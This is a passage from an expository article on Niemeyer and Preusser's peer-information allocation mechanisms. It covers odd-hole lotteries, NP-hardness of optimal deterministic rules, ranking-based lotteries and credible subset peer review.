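| Always give the good to Cai | 4 | 3 | 2.67 | 2 |
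| Ada or Ben as the juror | 4 | 3.25 | 3 | 2.5 |
| Cai as the juror | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Lottery | 4 | 3.5 | 3.33 | 3 |
| A principal who knew all types | 5 | 4.5 | 4.33 | 4 |

When ρ is 0, Cai is as good as anyone at four of the five profiles, and the principal loses nothing by using him only as a recipient. When ρ reaches ½, she does equally well by using him only as a juror. For values of ρ in between, the lottery uses him as both. Suppose Ada reports r and Ben reports d. Cai then gets the good with probability ½ whatever he reports. The remaining probability goes to Ben if Cai reports b and to Ada if he reports c, and stays with the principal if he reports f.

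The lottery's advantage is greatest at ρ = ⅓, where it yields 10/3 and the best deterministic mechanism yields 3, a gain of one ninth. The example was designed to produce such a gain. In the version forthcoming in *Theoretical Economics*, Niemeyer and Preusser name both of the lottery's features as ways in which optimal mechanisms improve on review panels: they take information from people who can still win, and they use lotteries to loosen the constraints that honesty imposes.

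No other DIC mechanism beats the lottery while ρ is between 0 and ½. Let x₁ to x₇ be the chances that some DIC mechanism gives to the seven promises. Any two neighbours' chances add up to at most 1. At ρ = 0 the benefit is

(x₁ + x₂) + (x₃ + x₄) + (x₄ + x₅) + (x₆ + x₇) ≤ 4,

and at ρ = ½ it is

(x₇ + x₁) + ½(x₂ + x₃) + ½(x₃ + x₄) + ½(x₄ + x₅) + ½(x₅ + x₆) ≤ 3.

The benefit of any mechanism is linear in ρ, so at values in between it cannot lie above the straight line from 4 to 3, which is 4 − 2ρ, the benefit of the lottery. A mechanism can reach this line at an intermediate ρ only if every sum in the two expressions is 1. All seven pairs of neighbours appear in these sums, and this forces every chance to be ½, as the next argument shows.

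Niemeyer and Preusser call the lottery uniquely optimal in this range, which is true of everything that affects the principal's benefit. But two of the nine worthless promises apply only at profiles that cannot occur and that lie off the loop. These are the promises to Ada if the others report d and f, and to Ben if the others report l and b. The principal can set them at any chance up to ½ without gaining or losing anything.

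### Going round the loop

Suppose the lottery were a weighted average of several DIC mechanisms. Each mechanism must give a chance of 0 to every promise to which the lottery gives 0, since non-negative numbers average to 0 only if all of them are 0. Where two neighbours on the loop meet, their chances add up to 1 in the lottery. They must also add up to 1 in each mechanism, because the sum cannot exceed 1 in any mechanism and its average is 1.

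Let x be the mechanism's chance for promise 1. The chances then alternate, so promises 2, 4 and 6 have 1 − x and promises 3, 5 and 7 have x. But promise 7 also meets promise 1, at ldc, so promise 1 must have a chance of 1 − x. Hence x = 1 − x, and x = ½. The mechanism is therefore the lottery itself, so the lottery is not an average of other mechanisms, which makes it an extreme point.

The argument works only if the number of promises is odd. In a loop of six, the chances would alternate between x and 1 − x, which is consistent for any x. The principal could then toss one coin in advance to decide whether to keep the odd-numbered or the even-numbered promises. With seven, the odd-numbered promises would include both 1 and 7, so keeping them would require her to give the good to both Ada and Ben at ldc.

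Counting profiles leads to the same conclusion. Neighbouring promises on the loop overlap at seven type profiles, and each promise covers two of them. A deterministic DIC mechanism that gave the good to one of the lottery's two agents at every one of these profiles would have to split the seven profiles into pairs, which is impossible because seven is odd.

The loop also explains the anonymous three-agent mechanism that no lottery over deterministic ones can reproduce. Niemeyer and Preusser let each agent report one of the letters l, r, u, d, f, c and b. An agent wins with probability ½ if the other two reports form one of the pairs dc, rd, rb, ru, uf, lu or lc, in either order, and with probability 0 otherwise. These pairs are the conditions of the seven promises, with the names removed. Nobody's report affects their own chance, and swapping two agents' reports leaves the third agent's chance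 unchanged. The chances would add up to more than 1 only if every two of the three reports formed one of the seven pairs, which no three letters do.

### When a lottery of this kind exists

In Theorem 2 of *Optimal Allocation with Peer Information*, Niemeyer and Preusser prove that every extreme point of the set of DIC mechanisms is deterministic if and only if there are two agents or all agents have exactly two types. In every other case, at least one extreme point is a lottery.

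The loop shows where the boundary comes from. Each step around any hole in the feasibility graph, from one point where neighbouring promises meet to the next, changes one agent's type. Consecutive steps change different agents' types, because neighbouring promises go to different agents. By the end of the loop, every type must return to its starting value.

With two agents, the steps alternate between them, so their number is even. With two types per agent, each agent's type switches back and forth, so it changes an even number of times and the total is again even. An odd hole therefore needs at least three agents, one of whom has at least three types. In the example, Ada's and Ben's types change twice each, while Cai's goes from c to b to f and back to c. That makes seven steps, the fewest possible for an odd hole. Five steps would have to be split between two agents, with two steps by one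 and three by the other, and the agent with three would have to move twice in a row.

This reasoning shows where the odd holes are. To conclude that extreme points can be stochastic exactly when there are odd holes, Niemeyer and Preusser use two general theorems about perfect graphs. Suppose we colour the points of a graph so that no line connects two points of the same colour. In any group of points that all have lines to one another, each point then needs its own colour. A graph is perfect if the number of colours needed equals the size of the largest such group, both in the whole graph and in whatever remains after we delete some points. A loop of seven is not perfect because it needs three colours but has no three points that all have lines to one another.

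Chvátal proved in 1975 that every fractional stable set of a graph is a weighted average of stable sets if and only if the graph is perfect. By Lemma 1, every DIC mechanism is therefore a mixture of deterministic ones exactly when the feasibility graph is perfect. Perfection is hard to check from the definition, but by the Strong Perfect Graph Theorem, which Chudnovsky and colleagues published in 2006, a graph is perfect if and only if neither it nor its complement contains an odd hole. The complement has the same points, with lines exactly where the original graph has none.

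The complement of the feasibility graph has no odd holes. If two promises conflict, they both fall due at a single type profile, and any promise that conflicts with both falls due there too. So all the promises that conflict with both also conflict with one another. A hole of seven or more points in the complement would break this rule. A hole of five points in the complement would also be a hole of five points in the feasibility graph, which is impossible because odd holes there have at least seven points. Only odd holes in the feasibility graph itself therefore matter, and Theorem 2 follows.

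For two-type agents, the conclusion is related to the Birkhoff–von Neumann theorem, which states that every square table of non-negative numbers whose rows and columns each add up to 1 is a weighted average of such tables containing only 0s and 1s.

Theorem 4 describes where the randomness sits within a mechanism. The promises whose chances lie strictly between 0 and 1 can be divided into connected pieces, with no lines between different pieces. If the mechanism is an extreme point, every piece contains an odd hole. A piece without one would be a perfect graph, and by Chvátal's theorem its chances would be an average of stable sets. Promises outside the piece that conflict with it have a chance of 0, so the principal could replace the piece with any of these stable sets without promising the good twice. The mechanism would then be an average of other mechanisms, and therefore not an extreme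 point.

The converse holds if all chances are 0, ½ or 1. Two conflicting promises with chances of ½ together use up the whole good, so the argument about x and 1 − x fixes the chances on the hole at ½, and then those on the rest of the piece. With other chances the converse can fail. If we lower the chance of each of the seven promises to 0.4, the odd hole remains, but the mechanism is now an average of the original lottery, with weight 0.8, and a rule that never gives the good to anyone, with weight 0.2.

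How much a lottery can gain from an odd hole depends on the weights. If all seven promises had a weight of 1, the lottery would yield 3.5 and the best deterministic mechanism 3. On a loop of nine, they would yield 4.5 and 4, so the relative gain shrinks as loops get longer.

When the principal must always give the good away, stochastic extreme points exist if and only if there are at least four agents, rather than three, and at least one agent has three or more types (Theorem 8 in the same paper). The 2023 working paper presents the example with a fourth agent, who has nothing to report, is worth nothing to the principal, and gets the good when none of the other three does.

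Without such an agent, the principal cannot complete the lottery. The problem arises at ldf, a profile that is not on the loop. Ben's chance of winning there must be the same as at luf, since only his own report differs. Ada and Cai already share the whole good at luf, so his chance is 0. Cai's chance at ldf must likewise match his chance at ldc, where Ada and Ben share the good, so it is also 0. If somebody has to win at ldf, Ada must therefore win with certainty. But then she must also win with certainty at rdf, where only her own report differs, and this is impossible because Cai already has a chance of ½ there.

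### What the principal would have to do in practice

Niemeyer and Preusser do not expect stochastic extreme points to look much like the rules that organisations use, and they discuss two practical obstacles.

The simplest way to run a random mechanism is to draw a deterministic rule, announce it, and then collect reports. The agents need to understand only the rule drawn, such as "Ben is this year's juror". The principal cannot run a stochastic extreme point this way because, by definition, it is not a mixture of other dominant-strategy mechanisms.

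The principal cannot solve the problem by tossing the coins early and publishing the winner for each possible set of reports. Because the seven profiles do not divide into pairs, one of the promises on the loop would have different results at the two loop profiles it covers. For example, suppose the published results gave the good to Ada at ldc and to Cai at rdc. If Ben and Cai were going to report d and c, Ada would report l whatever her type. The principal must therefore toss the coins after the reports are in, or keep the results secret until then.

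The working paper proves more generally that no procedure with a deterministic outcome for every combination of messages can implement a stochastic extreme point in dominant strategies, even if the agents can send messages other than their types. Ernesto Rivera Mora shows that the principal can use a deterministic procedure if the agents randomise over their messages in just the right way. But each agent's strategy is then best only if the others follow theirs, so the principal loses some of the robustness that DIC mechanisms provide.

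The other obstacle is that the principal has to honour the coin toss even when she knows who the better candidate is. Let ρ be ⅓. If the reports are ruf, she knows that an award to Cai is worth 10/3 and an award to Ada is worth nothing, but she must still toss a coin between them. She must do the same for Cai and Ben if the reports are rub. Altogether, one award in five is one she knows to be worth nothing.

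If she always chose the better of the two, an agent could gain by lying. At ruf, Ada would be certain to lose. By reporting l instead of r, Ada would change the reports to luf, where an award to her appears to be worth 5, and she would win.

This lottery uses a coin toss at every profile that can occur, and the principal is indifferent about the result only at ldc. Randomisation might be easier to defend if it were rare or only broke ties between similar candidates.

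A panel can require the same kind of self-restraint from the principal. Suppose Cai is the only juror and reports b. The principal then knows that an award to Cai would be worth 10/3. She must refuse Cai, even though the best candidate, Ben, is worth 5 or 0 with equal probability, or 2.5 on average. However, anyone can see whether a juror has won, whereas a single award does not show whether the principal really tossed a coin. She could hold the draw in public once the reports are in, but this would reduce confidentiality. In the lottery example, everyone could infer from a draw between Ada and Ben that the reports were ldc.

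Both obstacles look different if the good is a budget and the principal's benefit rises in proportion to each agent's share. She can then pay half to each of the two agents without tossing a coin, and she can publish the complete rule before she asks for reports. But at ruf she still has to pay half the budget to Ada, knowing that it will do no good.

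## Finding the best rule when agents have many possible types

The seven-promise lottery needs only twelve type profiles, but real agents usually have many more than two or three possible reports. If Ada scores two rivals from 0 to 10, she has 121. Each extra type adds new promises, which create new odd loops. With enough types, most extreme points are lotteries, and the principal may have no quick way to find the best deterministic rule.

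### Counting the extreme points

Niemeyer and Preusser prove in Theorem 3 of the 2025 version that, with three or more agents, the deterministic share of the extreme points goes to zero as every agent's number of types grows. If there are n agents and each has at least m types, then

extreme points ≥ (1 + (m − 2) / (3(n + 1)⁹)) × deterministic mechanisms.

The 9 comes from a loop of nine promises. Let Ada, Ben and Cai each have three types, numbered 1 to 3, and consider these rules:

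- Ada wins if Ben and Cai report the same number.
- Cai wins if Ada and Ben report the same number.
- Ben wins if Ada's number is one above Cai's, with 1 counting as one above 3.

Each rule stands for three promises. Each of the nine is in conflict with exactly two others, and these conflicts form a single closed loop, so this is an odd hole. Neighbours on the loop meet at nine type profiles.

Any deterministic DIC mechanism can be modified to include this loop. Every promise on the loop gets a chance of ½. At the nine profiles where neighbours on the loop meet, their chances add up to 1, so any other promise that the old mechanism kept there drops to 0. Old promises that meet the loop only at other profiles drop from 1 to ½, and the rest stay the same. The chances still add up to at most 1 at every profile. The new mechanism is also an extreme point, because an odd loop fixes its own chances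 at ½, and each promise that dropped to ½ has a chance that must add up to 1 with that of a promise on the loop at some profile, which fixes it too.

At most (n + 1)⁹ deterministic mechanisms can lead to the same lottery. The lottery and the original mechanism's outcomes at the nine profiles together determine that mechanism, and each profile has n + 1 possible outcomes, since either one of the n agents wins or the principal keeps the good. The m types contain at least (m − 2)/3 disjoint groups of three, and each group supplies its own loop. Loops from different groups never conflict, so they lead to different lotteries. Multiplying the number of loops by the number of deterministic mechanisms and dividing by (n + 1)⁹ gives the bound. With more than three agents, the argument holds the other agents' types fixed along the loop.

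For three agents, the bound guarantees that stochastic extreme points outnumber deterministic ones only when every agent has more than 3 × 4⁹ = 786,432 types. Ada would have to score each of her two rivals on a scale from 0 to 886 to have that many types. For ten agents, the threshold is about seven billion types per agent.

Much of this is due to the method of proof. The seven-promise loop also fits into three types per agent, and applying the same argument to that case reduces 786,432 to 49,152. The count also leaves out lotteries built on several loops at once. The theorem does not determine the true crossing point for three agents.

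Some extreme points are optimal in many environments and others in few, so the share of extreme points that are lotteries is also not the chance that the best mechanism is a lottery. In the seven-promise loop, for example, suppose that only those seven promises have any weight, and that every way of dividing a fixed total weight among them is equally likely. Eight mechanisms can then be uniquely optimal: the seven that keep three promises, and the lottery. The lottery is one of these eight, but it is best with probability only 1/64, while each of the others is best with probability 9/64. On a loop of nine, the lottery's probability falls to 1/256.

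Theorem 3 shows that when agents have very many types, most candidates for the best rule are lotteries, but it gives no reason to think that the best rule for a particular principal's problem is a lottery.

### A network problem in disguise

Finding the best deterministic mechanism means finding the heaviest stable set in the feasibility graph, a network that links conflicting promises. This is a well-known hard problem for networks in general. The special structure of feasibility graphs doesn't make it easy in general, but it does with two agents, because the principal only has to compare two possible jurors.

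Niemeyer and Preusser show in Theorem 5 that the structure no longer helps once there are three agents. They turn the problem of finding a large stable set in an arbitrary network into an allocation problem, so a fast method for solving the allocation problem would also solve the stable set problem quickly.

The translation represents each point of the network by a promise to Ada. Two promises to Ada never conflict, so a line can't be represented by a direct conflict between the promises for its two points. Each line instead becomes a path of four promises, in which neighbouring promises conflict. Ben and Cai have one type for each point, and Ada has one type for each line. The promise for point 1 gives Ada the good if Ben and Cai both report 1. If a line joins points 1 and 2, the path runs from this promise through one to Ben and one to Cai, and ends at the promise to Ada for point 2.

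Take a triangle, with points 1, 2 and 3 and a line between every two of them. Its largest stable set has one point. The translation gives each agent three types and produces these paths:

| Line | Start | Next | Next | End |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | Ada, if Ben 1 and Cai 1 | Ben, if Ada 1–2 and Cai 1 | Cai, if Ada 1–2 and Ben 2 | Ada, if Ben 2 and Cai 2 |
| 2–3 | Ada, if Ben 2 and Cai 2 | Ben, if Ada 2–3 and Cai 2 | Cai, if Ada 2–3 and Ben 3 | Ada, if Ben 3 and Cai 3 |
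| 3–1 | Ada, if Ben 3 and Cai 3 | Ben, if Ada 3–1 and Cai 3 | Cai, if Ada 3–1 and Ben 1 | Ada, if Ben 1 and Cai 1 |

The ends of the paths coincide, so there are nine different promises. They form the same nine-promise loop as before, with Ada's types renamed. Suppose all 27 type profiles are equally likely, and an award is worth 1 if the other two agents send one of the listed pairs of reports and 0 otherwise. Each promise then contributes 1/9 to the principal's expected benefit.

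The target is a weight of 4, one for the triangle's largest stable set and one for each of its three lines. The principal can reach it by keeping Ada's promise for point 1 and one middle promise from each path:

- from line 1–2, the promise to Cai;
- from line 2–3, either promise, say the one to Ben;
- from line 3–1, the promise to Ben.

No two of these four conflict. A weight of 5 is impossible, because five promises on a loop of nine must include two neighbours.

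The same sum works for every network. The principal starts from a stable set in the original network and keeps Ada's promises for its points. Each line has at most one end in the set, so she can add one middle promise from each path, next to an end she left out. The total number of promises she keeps is the size of the stable set plus the number of lines.

She gains nothing by keeping Ada's promises at both ends of a path. Neither middle promise is then available, so she can swap one end promise for the middle promise beside it without loss. After all such swaps, no line in the original network joins two of the points she has kept, and she has at most one middle promise per line. So a network has k points with no line between any two of them exactly when the allocation problem has a deterministic mechanism of weight k plus the number of lines.

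In bigger networks Ada usually has more types than Ben and Cai, and one has to scale the values so that every promise has the same weight. Adding agents does not make the problem easier, since giving them the good may be worth nothing to the principal. If the principal must always give the good away, a fourth agent of this kind can receive it whenever the other three do not, so the problem remains as hard.

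### What NP-hard means

A problem is in the class NP if a proposed solution is quick to check, and in the class P if a solution is also quick to find. "Quick" means that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the problem. A problem is NP-hard if a quick method for it would give a quick method for every problem in NP.

*Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), a post by the computer scientist Lance Fortnow on the blog Computational Complexity, gives the example of finding 300 Facebook users who are all friends with one another. Checking a list of 300 names is easy, but nobody knows a way to find such a list that is much faster than trying every group of 300. A stable set is the opposite, a group in which no two people are friends.

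Theorem 5 assumes that P and NP differ, which most complexity theorists believe but no one had proved as of early December 2026. Under that assumption, no method finds the best deterministic mechanism quickly in every case.

It is no longer safe to say, as textbooks used to, that NP-hard problems probably need exponential time. Anthropic's *A 2ᵒ⁽ⁿ⁾ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which held that 3-SAT, the standard NP-hard problem about logical formulas, takes time exponential in the number of variables. This has made no practical difference so far. In *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, Szeider calculated the input size at which a similar algorithm from OpenAI begins to beat exhaustive search, and no computer's memory could hold an input that large.

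### Why the best lottery is easier to find

The principal can avoid the difficulty by allowing lotteries. She then chooses a probability for each promise, and because her benefit and the constraints are both linear in these probabilities, her problem is a linear programme. Algorithms such as the ellipsoid method solve linear programmes in a number of steps that grows polynomially with their size. The best mechanism overall is therefore quick to find relative to the number of type profiles, although the best deterministic one is not.

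The set of all DIC mechanisms is larger than the set of deterministic ones but easier to search. It has no gaps, so an algorithm can move through it and improve the benefit step by step. Deterministic mechanisms are isolated points, so a small improvement to one of them usually produces a mechanism that is not deterministic.

On the nine-promise loop, the linear programme sets every promise's chance at ½, so its solution doesn't show which four promises to keep if the principal can't use a lottery.

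"Quick" depends on how one measures the size of the problem, and type profiles multiply fast. Suppose that each agent privately judges every other agent to be good or bad, and has no other information:

| Agents | Types per agent | Type profiles | Chances to choose |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4 | 64 | 48 |
| 4 | 8 | 4,096 | 2,048 |
| 5 | 16 | 1,048,576 | 327,680 |
| 10 | 512 | about 1.2 × 10²⁷ | about 2.4 × 10²⁵ |

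A laptop can solve the programme instantly for four agents and in reasonable time for five. With ten, the programme is too large even to write down. A polynomial-time algorithm therefore does not help a funding agency with 200 applicants unless the environment has some regularity that shrinks the programme.

### Two types each: matchings on a cube

If every agent has exactly two types, the best deterministic mechanism is also the best overall, and finding it is a standard matching problem. The type profiles are the corners of a cube with one dimension per agent. A promise to an agent covers two corners that differ only in that agent's type, so it corresponds to an edge of the cube. Two promises conflict when their edges share a corner. A deterministic DIC mechanism is therefore a matching, meaning a set of edges that share no corners. The principal wants the matching with the greatest total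 weight, and fast algorithms for finding it have long been known.

With two agents the cube is a square, which has seven matchings. The empty matching is the rule that never gives the good away. Each of the four single edges is a rule in which one agent wins if the other sends a particular report. Each of the two pairs of opposite edges is a rule with a fixed winner.

The number of matchings rises steeply with the number of agents. *Number of matchings in n-cube*, in the On-Line Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences (OEIS), lists 108 for three agents, 41,025 for four, 13,803,794,944 for five and about 7.2 × 10²¹ for six. If the good must always go to somebody, every corner has to lie on one of the matching's edges, and the matching is called perfect. According to OEIS's *Number of perfect matchings in n-cube*, there are 2 perfect matchings for two agents, 9 for three, 272 for four and 589,185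 for five.

The count of 9 agrees with what Holzman and Moulin proved about three agents. Three of the rules have a fixed winner, and in the other six one agent chooses between the remaining two. If the good does not have to be awarded, only 52 of the 108 mechanisms for three agents with two types each are jury mechanisms. One of the other 56 gives the good to Ada if Ben and Cai both report their first type, to Ben if Ada reports her first type and Cai his second, and to Cai if Ada and Ben both report their second. Each agent can win, and each agent's report can affect whether the others win.

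With six such agents, there are 7.2 × 10²¹ mechanisms, but the principal can find the best one without checking them all. A computer can immediately solve the corresponding matching problem, which has only 64 corners and 192 edges.

### More than one unit

Suppose the principal has k identical units, say k equal grants, and no agent can use more than one. Each chance is still between 0 and 1, but the chances at a type profile may now add up to as much as k. The feasibility graph is no longer enough, because with two units, two promises at the same type profile can both be kept, and a conflict arises only when there is a third. Niemeyer and Preusser treat the case of several units in Theorem 13.

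Some results for k units follow from the case of one unit. Suppose there are at least k + 2 agents, and the principal gives k − 1 of them a unit each, whatever anyone reports. At least three agents then compete for the last unit. If one of these has three or more types, the principal can allocate that unit by the seven-promise lottery. The resulting rule is still an extreme point, because a chance of 1 can only be an average of 1s, and the loop fixes the other chances as before. The hardness also carries over, because if awards to k − 1 of the agents are worth far more than any other award, the best rule always serves those agents, and the principal must then solve the one-unit problem for the rest.

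The problem remains easy when each agent has two types. A deterministic mechanism for k units is then a set of edges of the cube with at most k at any corner, and every extreme point is still deterministic. The linear programme stays about the same size whatever the number of units.

### From hard to compute to hard to describe

Niemeyer and Preusser conclude from the hardness result that exactly optimal mechanisms are "impractically complex", a strong phrase from the abstract of the forthcoming version. They reason that a simple description of the best mechanism would let the principal work it out quickly, which Theorem 5 rules out for deterministic mechanisms unless P equals NP.

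This is a good argument that nobody will find a recipe of the form "compute a few averages, then compare them" that always yields the best deterministic rule for three agents. It covers even recipes nobody has thought of yet, which a list of counterexamples could not do. But a description of the best rule can still be short and exact if it is allowed to be hard to carry out, as in "keep the heaviest set of promises that never conflict".

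The hardness result also concerns the worst case. In the environments used in the reduction, the value of an award depends on whether two reports match an arbitrary network, and no grant programme values awards this way. When agents are exchangeable and numerous, the best jury is nearly optimal and easy to describe. With three agents and ten types each, the principal has only 300 promises to consider, and exhaustive methods with sensible shortcuts often succeed on problems of that size.

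The argument needs more support for stochastic mechanisms, because the linear programme finds the best one quickly. Two of the paper's results help extend it. Every deterministic mechanism is uniquely optimal in some environment, so a description of all optimal mechanisms has to include all the deterministic ones. It also has to include lotteries, which become more numerous as the number of types grows and which each contain at least one odd hole.

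The first point is weaker than it looks. When a deterministic mechanism is the only optimum, the linear programme finds it easily. The problem is hard only when some lottery does at least as well as the best deterministic rule, and then only for a principal who refuses to use lotteries. The second point relies on the number of rules, which is a poor guide to complexity. With two candidates and one juror who has m types, there are 3ᵐ deterministic rules, counting the option to keep the good, yet the best one in every environment is to give the good to whichever candidate the juror's report favours.

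A stronger argument for the conclusion is that the principal would need to know too much. To set up the linear programme for five agents who judge one another good or bad, she needs 327,680 weights, each combining the probability of a list of reports with the expected benefit given that list. No agency has that much data, and errors in the weights could easily do more harm than using a decent rule instead of the best one. The solution is a table of the same length, with no pattern she could use to explain to a disappointed applicant why he lost. The applicants have an easier task, since each only has to see that his own report does not enter his own row of the table.

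Niemeyer and Preusser therefore give up exact optimality and propose ranking-based mechanisms, which need only each agent's peer value and rank.

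## A lottery among agents who rank high whatever they report

To run a ranking-based mechanism, the principal needs each agent's peer value and one number p that sets the size of the top group. Niemeyer and Preusser prove that in large groups such a mechanism can do almost as well as the best one, provided no single agent's report matters too much.

### From peer values to chances

Let n be the number of agents, and choose p so that pn is a whole number. With 200 applicants and p = 10%, for example, the top group has 20 places. The principal then takes four steps:

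1. She collects the reports and computes every agent's peer value vᵢ(θ₋ᵢ).
2. She orders the agents from the highest peer value to the lowest, using a list fixed in advance to break ties. An agent's place in this order is its rank rᵢ(θ).
3. For each agent, she works out the rank it would have had under every report it could have sent, holding the other reports fixed. The worst of these is its robust rank, r*ᵢ(θ₋ᵢ) = max over θ′ᵢ of rᵢ(θ′ᵢ, θ₋ᵢ).
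4. She gives agent i the good with probability 1/(pn) if its robust rank is at most pn and its peer value is not negative. Everyone else gets nothing, and she keeps the good with the remaining probability.

An agent cannot change its own peer value, but it can change its rank by raising or lowering the peer values of others. Suppose Ada ranks fourth among 20 applicants, with a peer value of 0.72. She has reviewed Fay, who is second with 0.74, and Dev and Eve, who are just behind her with 0.70 and 0.69. She could fall to sixth by praising all three, which would lift Dev and Eve above her, or rise to third by disparaging them, which would push Fay below her. Her robust rank is therefore 6, so she is eligible if the top group has at least six places.

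If eligibility depended on actual rank and the top group had three places, Ada could become eligible by marking Fay down. Her robust rank allows for every report she could have made, so it depends only on the other agents' reports, as does her peer value. Her own report therefore can't change her chance of receiving the good, which makes the mechanism DIC.

The mechanism also never gives out more than one unit. An agent whose robust rank is at most pn also has an actual rank of at most pn, because the worst case includes the report the agent sent. At most pn agents can have an actual rank that high, and each has a chance of at most 1/(pn), so the chances add up to at most 1.

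The principal can run the lottery by putting pn slips in a hat, writing each eligible agent's name on one slip, and leaving the rest blank. If she draws a blank, she keeps the good. She must leave the blanks in the draw because, without them, an eligible agent's chance would rise whenever another agent became ineligible, and agents could gain by rating each other lower.

### How often the good goes to somebody

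Informational size, written δ here, is the largest change in its own rank that any one agent can cause, as a share of n. If each agent's report can change the peer values of at most five others, it can change the agent's own rank by at most five places, because the agent's order relative to everyone else stays the same. In that case, δ is at most 5/n.

An agent within the top n(p − δ) places stays within the top pn whatever it reports. At least n(p − δ) agents are therefore eligible, if their peer values are not negative, and the principal gives the good away with a probability of at least

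n(p − δ) / (pn) = 1 − δ/p.

With 100 agents and p = 10%, the principal gives the good away with a probability of at least 50 per cent, because the top group has ten places and up to five of them might go to agents who could leave the group by changing their reports. With 1,000 agents, the top group has 100 places, up to five might still go to such agents, and the minimum rises to 95 per cent. The principal may well give the good away more often than this.

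A larger top group leaves fewer blanks but lets in weaker agents. Take 1,000 agents with evenly spread peer values, so that the agent ranked r is worth 1 − r/1,000, and let each be able to move its own rank by five places:

| Threshold p | Places | Good goes to an agent at least | Expected benefit at least |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10 | 50% | 0.50 |
| 5% | 50 | 90% | 0.88 |
| 10% | 100 | 95% | 0.90 |
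| 20% | 200 | 97.5% | 0.88 |
| 50% | 500 | 99% | 0.74 |

The best agent is worth 0.999, so at p = 10% the principal loses at most about a tenth. With only 100 agents, the best threshold is about 30%, and the guarantee falls to about 0.73.

### Why the loss vanishes in large groups

Theorem 6 in the 2025 version of Niemeyer and Preusser's paper considers a growing number of agents. If informational size tends to zero and the environments are regular, the difference in performance between the best DIC mechanism and ranking-based mechanisms with suitable thresholds also tends to zero. Regularity means, roughly, that agents a small fraction of the way down the ranking are worth nearly as much as the agent at the top. It rules out groups in which one agent is far better than all the others.

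The proof compares the lottery with a benchmark that no DIC mechanism can beat. At each type profile, a DIC mechanism yields the sum of the agents' peer values, weighted by their chances of getting the good. These chances add up to at most 1, so the mechanism yields at most V, which is the highest peer value or, if all peer values are negative, 0.

The lottery falls short of V for two reasons. It may keep the good, which happens with probability at most δ/p when the top peer values are not negative. It may also pick an agent other than the best, but that agent still ranks within the top pn. Let G(p) be the expected gap between V and the peer value at rank pn, counting negative values as 0. No award is worth more than 1, so

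expected loss ≤ δ/p + G(p).

The first term is small when p is large, and the second is small when p is small. The principal can make both small by letting p shrink more slowly than δ. If p is the square root of δ, for instance, then δ/p is also the square root of δ, which tends to zero, and G(p) tends to zero by regularity.

Unlike the result that a large jury comes close to the optimum, this argument does not require agents to be interchangeable. The lottery can use knowledge that only a few neighbours have, because those neighbours can inform the principal and still have a chance of receiving the good.

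### Nine profiles that defeat every jury

Niemeyer and Preusser show how much this can matter in an environment with nine possible type profiles, in which three agents have three types each and which they copy over many groups. The nine-promise loop from the counting argument supplies an environment of this kind. Number the types 1 to 3, with 1 counting as one above 3, and let the following nine profiles be equally likely:

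| Types | Profiles | An award is worth 1 to | An award is worth 0 to |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three have the same number | 3 | Ada, Cai | Ben |
| Ben and Cai have the same number, and Ada's is one above | 3 | Ada, Ben | Cai |
| Ada and Ben have the same number, and Cai's is one below | 3 | Ben, Cai | Ada |

No jury can choose a good winner with probability above 2/3. A juror who knows only her own number still considers the three rows equally likely, so either of the other two agents is a good choice with probability 2/3. Two jurors together know whether the third agent is worth the award, but they have nobody else to give it to, so they also succeed with probability 2/3.

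A ranking-based mechanism with two places always picks a good recipient. If Ben and Cai both report 2, Ada's peer value is 1. She can make Cai look equally good by reporting 2, or Ben by reporting 3, but not both, so she never falls below second place. The same holds for Ben and Cai whenever their peer values are 1. Each of the two best agents therefore gets the good with probability ½. The best deterministic mechanism keeps four of the nine promises, which cover eight of the nine profiles, so it yields 8/9.

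The gap can survive in a large population. For example, a region might contain many groups of three households, one of which has been flooded. Everybody knows which group it is, but only its members know anything about each other, and aid is worth nothing to the other groups. Jurors from those groups add no information, so the best jury's value stays at 2/3, while the lottery still yields 1.

If floods had hit every group independently, a jury would do much better. The principal could make two members of each group jurors and look for a group whose third member deserved the aid. With five groups, she would find one with probability 242/243. A jury therefore does poorly under local knowledge only when the principal cannot choose among many groups.

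### Several units and the credible subset

If the principal has k identical units and the top group has at least k places, she gives each eligible agent a chance of k/(pn) of receiving one. In the lottery with slips, she draws k times from the hat. Theorem 12 in the appendix of the 2025 version extends Theorem 6 to k units.

If no agent can move its own rank by more than m places and the top group has k + m places, the k best agents are certain to be eligible. Each of them wins with probability k/(k + m). If peer values are not negative, the principal therefore gets at least this fraction of what the k best would yield. With 100 grants and m = 5, the fraction is 95 per cent. With one grant and the same m, it is one in six. A principal with many units thus loses little, even if a few agents are far better than the rest.

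The same fraction appears in the credible subset mechanism, which *Impartial Peer Review* (Kurokawa, Lev and colleagues, 2015) presented in response to a US National Science Foundation experiment in which applicants reviewed one another's proposals. Each applicant rates m proposals and each proposal receives m ratings. The natural rule is to fund the k proposals with the highest average ratings, but applicants can then gain by marking down their rivals.

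Credible subset adds to these k proposals every other proposal that would have made the top k if its author had given zeros to everyone. The enlarged group is the set S of credible proposals. Giving zeros is the best an applicant can do for his own rank, so whether his proposal belongs to S does not depend on the ratings he sent. An applicant can push down at most the m proposals he reviewed, which implies that S has at most k + m members. With probability |S|/(k + m), the mechanism funds k members of S chosen at random, and otherwise it funds nobody. Each credible proposal's chance is

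|S|/(k + m) × k/|S| = k/(k + m),

however many credible proposals there are.

With ten grants and three reviews per applicant, if S has 11 members, the mechanism awards all ten grants with probability 11/13 and none with probability 2/13. If it always awarded them, each credible applicant would win with probability 10/11 when S has 11 members and 10/13 when it has 13, so an applicant could gain by giving a low rating that removes a rival from S. This is why the mechanism sometimes has to fund nobody, and why the ranking-based lottery needs blank slips.

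Kurokawa and colleagues note that the principal can avoid withholding all ten grants at once by varying the number of proposals funded, as long as each credible one keeps its chance of k/(k + m). In the example, the principal would fund eight or nine proposals, 8.46 on average. Kurokawa and colleagues also suggest that a large conference could ignore the problem and always accept k papers. The 2013 International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence accepted 413 papers, and each reviewer handled fewer than ten. With nine reviews each, the guarantee is 413/422, or 98 per cent, and removing one rival from S would raise an author's chance by only about a quarter of a percentage point.

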